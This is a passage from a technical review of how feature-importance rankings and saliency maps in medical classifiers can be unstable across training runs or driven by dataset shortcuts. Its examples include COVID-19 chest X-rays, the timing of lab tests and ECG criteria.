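If importance is proportional to the number of trees that use a feature, the ratio of the two scores is 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9 the ratio is about 5.3, so with 100 trees, 84 would use one feature and 16 the other. A different seed could reverse which feature scores higher.

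This calculation exaggerates the gap. In simulations with ρ = 0.9, the ratio of the split counts was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. One reason is that a single yes-or-no split captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature, and later trees may capture the rest by splitting on either feature. But even a ratio of 1.3 ranks one feature above the other.

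Other kinds of model divide importance differently between two nearly identical features. If a Lasso drops one of them, the ratio of their scores becomes infinite. A random forest builds its trees independently, so with many trees the two features should get almost equal scores. This makes the ranking fairer but not more stable, because small chance differences then decide the order.

### Equally accurate models

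Changing the random seed produces only some of the models that fit the data. The set of all models whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest is called the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident.

Suppose the outcome is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.6x₃ plus noise with variance 1. All three features are standardised and normally distributed, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.98, and x₃ is independent of both. Moving weight d from x₂ to x₁ adds 2d²(1 − 0.98) to the mean squared error. Moving all of x₂'s weight (d = 0.5) adds only 0.01.

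| Model | Mean squared error | Mean absolute SHAP, x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.6x₃ | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| x₁ + 0.6x₃ | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 |
| x₂ + 0.6x₃ | 1.01 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The last two models have exactly the same error but rank the features in opposite orders: x₁, x₃, x₂ and x₂, x₃, x₁. Kendall's τ is −1 and the top-1 overlap is 0. A test on 500 patients couldn't reliably distinguish either model from the first, because the standard error of the difference in error is about 0.009.

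These are interventional SHAP values. With observational values, x₁ scores 0.42 and x₂ scores 0.39 in the second model, and the scores are swapped in the third. The gap is much smaller, but the ranking still reverses between the two models.

### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues prove that no choice of method can avoid this. They ask for three properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature a a higher score than feature b, the ranking for that model puts a above b.
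- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, so it has no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP values.)

The proof assumes only that one of the models scores a above b and another scores b above a. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features above the other, say a above b. Because it is stable, it also ranks a above b for the model that scores b higher. But a faithful ranking must rank b above a for that model, which is a contradiction.

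The argument is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Caraker and colleagues show that the assumption holds when exchanging two features, a and b, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and the class of models is symmetric in the two features. For any model that scores a above b, exchanging the features then gives an equally accurate model that scores b above a. If the training procedure is also symmetric in the two features, each order comes up half the time.

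Real features are rarely interchangeable, so how often their order changes depends on how different they are. Let Δ be the gap between their average scores over many runs, and σ the standard deviation of the gap from run to run. If the gap is roughly normally distributed, the share of runs that reverse the usual order is

Φ(−Δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For worst perimeter and worst area, the average scores were 0.940 and 0.901 and Δ/σ was about 0.15, so about 44% of runs should reverse the order. Two runs would then disagree 49% of the time, close to the 48% observed.

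A high correlation between two features is therefore not enough to make their ranking unstable. On data from a lending site, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and their order never became unstable. It is less clear how large a difference is needed to prevent flips. At a correlation of 0.9, flips disappeared in one of the researchers' simulations once the two coefficients differed by 0.2, but in another they continued until the difference reached 1.

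The theorem concerns the order of features within a correlated group. In a simulation with four independent groups of five features and a correlation of 0.9 within each group, features from the same group swapped places in 48% of comparisons, and features from different groups did so in fewer than 2%. But a single feature can also move relative to features in other groups. In the table of three models, x₃ ranks first when the importance is split between x₁ and x₂, and second when one of them has all of it, although x₃'s own score stays the same.

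### How common is it?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 71 of the datasets, at least two features had a correlation above 0.5 in magnitude. The researchers called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, three or more of the 20 models (over 10%) ranked the two features in the less common order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

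The standard is easy to meet because a single pair of features is enough, even if both rank so low that nobody would look at them. Datasets with more features contain more pairs, and so have more chances to meet it.

Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate of how often a pair of features reverses order. A pair that truly reverses in 10% of runs would be detected only about a third of the time, so the researchers call 68% a lower bound. But a pair that truly reverses in 5% of runs would also cross the threshold 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs could easily be counted as having a reversal because of such pairs. The survey makes it likely that some part of a published ranking would change on retraining, but it doesn't establish how often the top three features would change.

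### Averaging, grouping and ties

Training many models and averaging their importance scores reduces the effect of chance differences between runs. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models lowered the flip rate within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%.

Some pairs of features need far more models to rank reliably. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was 45% with one model, 44% with averages of five models and 30% with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report 0% for averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so they had no second average to compare with the first. Their formula for the number of models needed to get the order right 95% of the time, 2.71 · σ²/Δ², gives about 120 for this pair.

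An average also may not describe the one model a hospital uses, because it summarizes what the training procedure tends to produce. If the hospital's model is x₂ + 0.6x₃ from the table, averaging over many runs would give x₁ and x₂ about 0.40 each, although the model does not use x₁. Averaging thus strengthens the case for premise 2 but weakens the case for premise 1.

Ranking groups of correlated features avoids much of this conflict. If x₁ and x₂ count as one group, their scores add up to 0.80 in all three models, ahead of x₃ at 0.48. The breast cancer ranking would then list "size of the nucleus" as a single entry, which may be all that a pathologist means by the criterion. However, someone has to decide which features belong together. Caraker and colleagues suggest a correlation of 0.5 as the cut-off, but features with that correlation can have quite different medical meanings.

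Removing near-duplicate features before training also stabilises the ranking, but readers may not realise that a removed feature would have worked just as well. Removing features also changes the model and can discard useful information.

The remaining option is to give up completeness and report ties. Caraker and colleagues propose training M models, at least five, and calculating for each pair

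Z = |average difference in score| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M).

If Z is below 1.96, the two features count as tied. The test applies to their average order, so passing it doesn't make a single model's ranking reliable. The researchers' formula for how often a pair flips in single runs, Φ(−Z/√M), gives 35% with M = 25 models and Z = 1.96, although they write that pairs above the threshold flip in about 2.5% of cases or fewer.

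Reporting ties can leave much of the ranking undecided. One method ranks two features only when their confidence intervals don't overlap. It had a flip rate of 3.1% at a correlation of 0.9, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

### Averaging the models first

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* for averaging earlier, by combining the predictions of several models into one ensemble and then computing the ensemble's importance scores.

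In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, the model included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, although x₁ and x₂ were irrelevant near copies of each other. Another training run might produce the same term with the signs reversed. In each model, the term gives both features a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.29, and averaging the scores across the two models doesn't change it. Averaging the models' predictions instead cancels the two terms, so both features correctly score zero.

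Paillard and colleagues don't analyse mean absolute SHAP values, but they prove a related result for the method of leaving a feature out and refitting. The error in its importance score depends mainly on how much worse the models predict than the best possible model. Averaging scores doesn't make the models any better, whereas averaging predictions does. For squared loss, the ensemble's error in the importance score is smaller by a factor of

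r + (1 − r)/B,

apart from noise in the test data, where B is the number of models and r the correlation between their predictions. Ten models with r = 0.5 would reduce the error to 55%.

The benefit depends on the importance measure. SAGE also benefits clearly. Permutation importance and its conditional version benefit little, because they evaluate the same model before and after shuffling, so much of its error cancels. Integrated Gradients gives identical scores for each case under the two procedures, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

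In a test on 46,382 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study, ten models predicted body mass index from blood proteins. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the average single model. Both procedures gave high scores to leptin, a hormone that fat cells produce, but only the ensemble gave clearly positive scores to two proteins that biologists link to insulin and fat mass. Paillard and colleagues count this in favour of their method, again judging a ranking by its agreement with experts.

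Their breast cancer experiment is better evidence because they knew which features were uninformative. Of 50 genes, they left the data unchanged for ten that earlier research had linked to subtypes of the disease, and shuffled the values of the other 40 among the patients. The ensemble's ranking recovered the ten genes faster than the averaged scores did. In simulations, its rankings also varied less from one part of the data to another.

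The apparent conflict with Caraker and colleagues, who argue that averaging scores is the best way to get a stable ranking, arises because the two groups are estimating different things. Averaged scores estimate what a typical training run would produce, while Paillard and colleagues want the importance a feature would have in the best possible model. If a hospital uses the ensemble to make predictions, a ranking of the ensemble can also be faithful to the model in use. The theorem still applies because two ensembles trained with different seeds can rank nearly tied features differently.

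### A match that depends on the seed

Suppose a medical guideline lists x₁ as the main criterion and x₃ as the second, and doesn't mention x₂. The ranking of x₁ + 0.6x₃ matches the guideline, but the ranking of x₂ + 0.6x₃ puts the main criterion last. The two models are equally accurate, their predictions have a correlation of 0.985, and chance may have decided which of them the researchers trained. Yet by the usual argument, only the first has learned what the experts know.

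A mismatch between the ranking and the guideline is just as hard to interpret, because a model that ranks x₂ first may be using x₂ as a proxy for the information specified in the guideline.

These changes in ranking matter more for specific claims. In the study of weight-loss surgery by Algeffari and colleagues, weight and body mass index before the operation both ranked high. The two differ only by the patient's height, so their order could easily change with another seed, but the claim that body size matters would probably still hold. In the Frankfurt data, glucose's lead over body mass index (0.42 to 0.28) is also less likely to be an accident of training than the order of two nearly identical features.

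Training models of this size several times would take little compute and settle such questions, but it would not reveal an error that all the runs share. For example, if a hospital code predicts the outcome because of how the researchers collected the data, the code can rank first with every seed.

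## Dataset artefacts and features that stand in for something else

A hospital code at the top of a ranking looks odd, so a careful reader would ask how the researchers collected their data. The same error is harder to notice when the feature's name sounds medically relevant. Any doctor would consider white blood cell count, but a classifier may use that column for information that has little to do with white blood cells. Premise 3, that the features represent what their names describe, then fails even if the ranking is faithful and stable.

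There are at least four ways for this to happen:

1. Confounder: something affects both the feature and the outcome. Men's and women's chests look different on an X-ray. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point out that if one sex has COVID-19 more often, a network can use signs of the patient's sex to predict the disease.
2. Trace of data collection: the feature shows where or how somebody recorded the case. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use microscope images from two hospitals, one set tinted pink and the other purple. If one hospital mostly does check-ups and the other treats breast cancer, the tint predicts cancer. Pathologists do look for unusually dark cell nuclei, so a high score for colour could pass for expertise.
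3. Leakage of the label: the feature exists in its present form only because somebody already knew the answer. Authors of medical articles draw arrows on X-rays to point out signs of disease, and a network trained on these pictures can look for arrows. Since the tip of an arrow lies next to the lesion, a coarse saliency map may seem to highlight the lesion itself. In the weight-loss study, current HbA1c leaked the label because it was part of the definition of remission.
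4. Proxy for a decision: the feature records what practitioners had already concluded. Doctors seldom order a blood count at 4 am unless a patient worries them, so the order itself predicts a bad outcome, whatever the result.

These features fail under different conditions. A difference between the sexes may be the same everywhere, in which case testing the classifier at another hospital won't reveal that it relies on that difference. The tint of the slides stops being useful at a hospital with a different laboratory. X-rays that no doctor has read yet have no arrows, so a network that relies on arrows fails when somebody uses it for diagnosis. A record of doctors' worry stays predictive as long as their habits stay the same, but it can't help a program that is meant to warn them. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data also came from doctors' decisions, although those decisions changed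 the patients' outcomes.

### When the order for a test predicts more than its result

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how much information hospital records contain about doctors' decisions. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals within one year to predict who would still be alive three years later. Each model used one of 272 common laboratory tests, along with the patient's age, sex and race.

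They first looked only at whether a patient had had each test, ignoring the result. Having had the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Patients who had had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely for 22. The 22 included cholesterol and other tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

Then they compared each test's result with its timing. The result included the measured value and any high or low flag from the laboratory. Timing covered the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. At least one of the two improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing did better than the result for 118 of those (68%).

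Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high one. The gap was larger for repeated tests. Survival was 78.9% after a normal count taken less than a day after the previous one, but 97.4% after a low count and 95.3% after a high count when at least a year had passed. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless they are concerned.

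The 68% figure depends on including the time between tests. When Agniel and colleagues used a single test and one variable at a time, the value or its flag was the best predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or weekday was the best for 118. Some blood values also rise and fall over the day for biological reasons, so the hour doesn't only reflect doctors' decisions. The models were deliberately simple, and timing may add less to a model that already includes the patient's diagnoses and medication.

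A classifier can learn some of this information from missing values, even if its table has no column for timing. Only 34% of the Boston patients had a white blood cell count in the study year. If a researcher fills in the missing counts with zeros, a decision tree can split on whether the count is above zero, which separates patients who had the test from those who didn't. The death rate was 7.1% among tested patients and, by subtraction, about 3.9% among the rest. Suppose a model outputs these two rates and otherwise ignores the count. "White blood cell count" then has a SHAP value of +2.1 percentage points for every tested patient and −1.1 for everyone else, an average magnitude of 1.4. The ranking would list a medically sensible test, even though the model treats a dangerously low count the same as a normal one.

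A dependence plot would show that this model relies on whether the count is missing, because the curve would jump between zero and the lowest real count and then stay flat. Filling in missing counts with the average wouldn't solve the problem, since a tree can isolate that exact value with two splits.

Summaries of repeated tests have a similar weakness. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia in *Hidden in plain sight* (2014). Patients whom anaesthetists rated as severely ill had laboratory results on five times as many days as those rated healthy. Suppose a table contains each patient's highest glucose value of the year. If all readings come from the same normal distribution, the highest of ten is on average about one standard deviation above the highest of two. The "highest glucose" feature therefore partly reflects how often doctors ordered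 the test.

Glucose was also among the tests whose timing predicted survival better than their results did. This doesn't directly undermine the Frankfurt ranking, because the outcome there was diabetes, which doctors diagnose from the glucose level. The timing would matter for a ranking from a model that predicts death or readmission.

Agniel and colleagues regard the timing of a test as signal, because a test ordered at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience and intuition, which the record usually doesn't contain in any other form. But a classifier that uses this timing has learned to detect the doctor's worry without learning the knowledge behind it. Agniel and colleagues add that no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chances.

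### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Often they had taken the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another, so a network could use any difference between the collections to predict the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design to see what such networks learn. They used 408 positive X-rays from figures in scientific articles and other online sources, and 112,120 negative X-rays from a single hospital in the United States.

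The networks did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. These networks also did well on their own data and poorly on the other dataset. Even in the Spanish data, the negative images came from one hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period.

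DeGrave and colleagues checked two other possible causes of the drop in accuracy. Simpler models did no better at new hospitals, so the network's complexity didn't explain the drop. The second possible cause was that X-rays published in articles might show more obvious disease than X-rays from everyone with a positive swab. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

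The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the letters marking the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the collections. Somebody who showed only the lung maps could have made the network look like a competent radiologist. Even a highlighted lung doesn't establish premise 3, because differences in exposure or image processing change the pixels inside the lungs too.

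A highlighted marker is weak evidence of a shortcut, as the watermark experiment showed, so the researchers also edited the images. They swapped the side markers between positive and negative X-rays. Markers in the positive collection's style raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and markers in the negative collection's style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top border of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks used differences in how patients were positioned.

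The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. A classifier could therefore use either kind of clue. Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals, since networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They inferred this from the lost half of the performance and the shortcuts that carry over, and did not measure it directly.

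Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, retrained ten published models on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The better data removed most of the drop in accuracy, but accuracy was much lower than in the original papers, many of which had reported AUCs above 0.90.

| Test images | Number | AUC, best model | AUC, all ten models |
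| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same British collection | 824 | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Leeds, not used in training | 11,204 | 0.78 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Granada, Spain | 852 | 0.71 | 0.59 to 0.71 |

The lower scores in Granada don't necessarily reflect shortcuts. In the British data, an X-ray counted as positive if the patient had a positive swab between 14 days before and 28 days after it, while in the Spanish data the swab had to be within 24 hours of the X-ray. Radiologists couldn't see any sign of the disease in 76 of the 426 positive images from Granada.

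For the best model, the maps consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but some also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. Wires and tubes stand in for medical decisions, because they show that doctors already considered the patient seriously ill. The heart's outline is ambiguous because it looks different when the beam passes from front to back, the usual method for patients too ill to stand. This method produced 83% of the positive training images and 65% of the negative ones, and the model raised more false alarms on images taken this way. Harkness and colleagues didn't edit the images to test these clues, and they describe the devices and annotations only as possible shortcuts.

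Harkness and colleagues tried to remedy this by cropping the images to the lungs for the three best models, but accuracy in Leeds fell slightly. Cropping removed many annotations but left tubes and bones in view, and it didn't address errors within the lungs. When they tested the best model on Leeds patients with known pneumonia status and left out those with other kinds of pneumonia, its AUC was 0.88. So the model had partly learned to recognise pneumonia in general, which a map of the lungs wouldn't show.

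Another approach is to train the network to focus on the lungs. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, add a penalty to the training objective whenever a heatmap has more weight outside the lungs than inside. A second penalty discourages the network from relying mostly on any one of shape, texture or brightness. Together the penalties raised one network's F1 score from 0.899 to 0.931. But a heatmap centred on the lungs is then no longer evidence that the network found the right place by itself, because it was trained to produce such heatmaps.

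The improvement was also measured on a single database with images from many sources, so source-specific clues may have helped in the test as well. The researchers enlarged the two smallest classes with rotated, mirrored or otherwise altered copies before dividing the images into training and test sets. Unless they kept each image and its copies in the same set, the test set contained near-duplicates of training images.

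### Planted tags, stripes and blur

DeGrave and colleagues could guess what to look for because they knew how the collections differed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations can also reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used hand X-rays sorted by stage of growth, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, they added an artefact to the training images of one class: a tag with the letters of a hospital, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

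To check that the networks had taken the shortcut, they then added the artefact to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the artefact's class. More than 85% switched in the networks they selected as shortcut networks, compared with fewer than 10% in the normal networks.

For saliency maps, they measured three things:

- Known signal: they gave the shortcut network an image with the artefact and compared its map with an ideal map that marks only the artefact. A high similarity is good.
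- Unknown signal: they gave both networks an image without the artefact, which is all that an unsuspecting user might have. If the two maps are very similar, the user has nothing to notice.
- False alarm: they gave the normal network an image with the artefact and compared its map with the shortcut network's map and with the ideal one. A high similarity means that the map suggests a shortcut the network doesn't use.

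Similarity was measured with an index of visual structure on which identical pictures score 1. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 were treated as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image.

| Artefact and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
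| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm (against shortcut network) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm (against ideal map) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm (against shortcut network) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

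The maps marked the tag when a shortcut network relied on it, but they marked it almost as clearly for networks that did not use it. For the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map was closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the shortcut network's (0.71). No method reliably showed the blur, even in blurred images.

The scores for unknown signals, 0.35 to 0.39, are harder to interpret. They count as weak similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, so the maps of the two networks did differ, yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps didn't reveal the shortcut. Maps from two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, in which case a user couldn't take the difference as a sign of the shortcut.

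The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's output responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. For the hands, the anatomical concepts were the regions a radiologist inspects, such as the finger joints and the wrist. TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, but it detected the blur less reliably. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, the scores of shortcut networks and normal networks didn't differ significantly. A radiologist who compared these scores with professional practice could therefore have found as much agreement in a network that relied on a hospital tag as in a normal one.

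The third kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. If the network relied on the tag, more tagged training images appeared near the top of the ranking for a tagged image. But to notice this, a user would have to pick a tagged image and recognise the tag as the common element. The share of top-ranked images from the correct class, which researchers use as a sign of quality, even went up in the shortcut networks.

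### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge a dog-breed classifier. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on artefacts and gave the other no warning. Participants saw the classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

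| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants clearly rejected the shortcut classifier only when they had been warned and saw TCAV scores. Unwarned participants still gave it a lower median rating with an explanation (3) than without one (4). However, participants who saw influential training images also gave the normal classifier a 3, so these explanations seem to have made people more doubtful in general. A 3 is also only the middle of the scale, which is a weak response to a classifier that changes its answer in more than 85% of cases when somebody adds an artefact.

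### Information that people don't see

Explanations may contain information about a shortcut that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human judge with a classifier. For each of three artefacts, they trained 200 networks to recognise simple shapes, 100 that relied on the artefact and 100 that did not. They then trained the judging classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network it came from. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind for training and from the other 30 for testing.

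The table shows how often it was right with maps from Integrated Gradients. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The "no clue" columns cover only images that lack the artefact and belong to classes that never had it in training.

| Artefact | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, no clue | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, no clue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square in a corner | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
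| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

For the 3D shapes, the judging classifier almost always recognised a shortcut network from a map of an image unrelated to the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these maps that would let a person do the same. The maps evidently depend on what the network learned, which gives some support to premise 1.

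They also criticise the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues. In a simple test with artificial explanations, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for the known signal, almost as high as the ideal maps. With the same noise, the judging classifier was right only 51% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues had reported near-zero similarity between random images, so the index seems to depend heavily on how researchers set it up.

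But these results don't give researchers a practical way to find unknown shortcuts. The judging classifier had learned from 140 networks whose reliance on that particular artefact was known. A hospital that wants to check one network has no such collection and couldn't build one without first knowing the artefact. Also, the comparison networks had learned from a clean dataset, so the classifier may have detected whether the artefact was in a network's training data rather than whether the network relied on it. The criticism of the similarity measures doesn't affect the study with 200 participants, which didn't use them.

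### Methods for finding and correcting shortcuts

Looking at saliency maps one by one is slow, and a user may never come across an image that contains the artefact. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, sorts the maps automatically. Delzer and Bender describe the procedure:

1. Compute a map for every image, usually with LRP.
2. Measure how similar the maps are to each other and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
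3. Divide the resulting network of links into clusters. Each cluster should correspond to one way in which the classifier reaches its decision.
4. Have a person who knows the subject look at the clusters and decide which of them represent shortcuts.

In one demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros in the training data were red and every other digit was white. The maps for the zeros formed two clusters, one where the classifier used colour and one where it used shape. The user could discover the reliance on colour without suspecting it beforehand, but still had to recognise that colour was irrelevant.

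To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program changes an image as little as possible, while keeping it realistic, until the classifier gives a different answer. For a classifier that detects smiles, the program might turn up the corners of the mouth. If it leaves the mouth alone and makes a watermark more visible, the classifier probably relies on the watermark.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses such images to correct the classifier. An expert decides whether each altered image's true class has changed. If it hasn't, the image goes into the training data with its original label, and the classifier learns from the enlarged dataset. The expert doesn't need to know what the shortcut is.

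Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others on five kinds of images, including the pink and purple tissue samples. Two of the others also use explanations. They estimate the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the artefact, then remove it or train the network to ignore it. The other two don't use explanations and give more weight to images that break the usual link between the artefact and the class. The methods that use explanations generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. This is the best evidence here that explanations can help with shortcuts, but it supports using them to change a classifier, not to prove what it knows.

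The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the artefact. In practice, somebody has to add these by hand or use SpRAy, which performed poorly when the artefact was complex or when images that broke the pattern were rare. Counterfactual knowledge distillation avoids these labels but requires a reliable judge. In experiments, an unbiased model can replace the human expert as judge, so success in them doesn't show how well a human would do.

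One of the datasets consists of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, which biologists classify as dormant or growing by the number of cell layers around the egg. Size isn't the criterion, but most growing follicles are larger, so a ranking with size at the top would look reasonable. Size alone classifies 82% of the images correctly and misclassifies 155 large dormant follicles and 117 small growing ones.

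Ordinary validation would often favour a classifier that used the shortcut. In some of the experiments, the artefact matched the class in 98% of both the 800 training images and the 200 validation images. A classifier that relied only on the artefact would score 98% on the validation set, higher than one that ignored it and scored 95%. Measuring accuracy separately on the images where the artefact did not match the class would reveal the problem, but the validation set contained only two of these in each class.

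## Rankings compared with expert criteria

Researchers usually judge whether a ranking matches expert knowledge by reading through it for features they recognise. A few studies have instead set out the expert criteria separately and scored rankings against them. The most detailed of these studies is about electrocardiograms (ECGs), for which textbooks state the measurements that decide a diagnosis. *ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, by Mehari, Sundar and colleagues, compared 20 ways of ranking features with the criteria in one cardiology textbook.

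### Twenty rankings of heart-trace features

A heart trace records voltages on the skin from twelve angles, called leads. Each beat starts with a small P wave from the heart's upper chambers. The tall, narrow QRS complex follows when the signal reaches the lower chambers (the ventricles), and the T wave appears as they recover. The researchers selected 117 features that cardiologists typically consider, such as the heights of waves in each lead and the intervals between them, and software from the University of Glasgow measured these automatically. Classifiers then had to separate healthy people from patients with one of three conditions:

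- First-degree AV block, a delay between the upper and lower chambers. The textbook uses one feature, the PR interval from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, which must exceed 200 milliseconds.
- Right bundle branch block, a fault in the pathway to the right ventricle. The criteria involve seven features, namely the duration of the QRS complex and six wave heights.
- Left bundle branch block, the same fault on the left side. The criteria involve 14 features, again QRS duration and a set of wave heights.

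Each dataset had 1,072 to 1,592 records, half of them from healthy people. Fifteen of the 20 rankings came from trained models, using SHAP, LIME, permutation importance or a measure built into the model. The other five used only the data. One of these came from the chi-square test, which checks each feature separately for a link with the diagnosis, and ranked the features by the strength of the evidence.

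For the two bundle branch blocks, the researchers scored the top five features of each ranking. A feature on the expert list earns 5 points in first place, 4 in second, and so on down to 1 in fifth. The score is the total as a percentage of the maximum, 15. For example, if the first, second and fourth features are on the list, the score is (5 + 4 + 2)/15, or 73%.

In a random ranking, every position has the same chance of holding a listed feature, so the average score is the percentage of all features that are on the list. That is 6 for right bundle branch block (7 of 117) and 12 for left (14 of 117). Mehari and colleagues also computed a more generous score, which counts any feature with a correlation of at least 0.7 with a listed one. This adds 28 features for left bundle branch block, so 42 of the 117 count as correct. A random ranking then scores 36 on average, and about one in five random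 rankings scores 60 or more.

| Ranking (averages over five runs) | Right, 7 features count | Left, 14 features count | Left, 42 features count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Chi-square test, no trained model | 87 | 33 | 100 |
| Logistic regression, weights | 93 | 33 | 60 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 72 | 33 | 94 |
| Gaussian process, built-in measure | 60 | 60 | 67 |
| Deep network, SHAP | 81 | 15 | 71 |
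| Deep network, LIME | 28 | 2 | 66 |
| Deep network, permutation importance | 10 | 0 | 5 |

### Where the rankings matched

All 20 methods ranked the PR interval first for AV block, as expected for a condition that cardiologists define by this interval. But the classifiers did not simply learn the textbook threshold of 200 milliseconds. That threshold classifies only 84% of the records correctly when applied to the software's measurements, because 236 of the 796 patients had a shorter interval. The researchers presume that the software measured the interval differently from the cardiologists who had labelled the traces. The best single threshold, 184 milliseconds, reaches 88%. The classifiers were right in 94% to 98% of test cases, so they must have used other features too. QRS duration and the height of the T wave in lead I each ranked in the top five for eight or nine methods, though neither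 is a criterion for AV block.

For right bundle branch block, the logistic regression weights scored 93, meaning that the first four features were on the expert list and the fifth was not. The chi-square test scored 87, higher than 14 of the 15 rankings from trained models. The features on the expert list differ so much between patients and healthy people that they can be found without a classifier. QRS duration alone separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.99.

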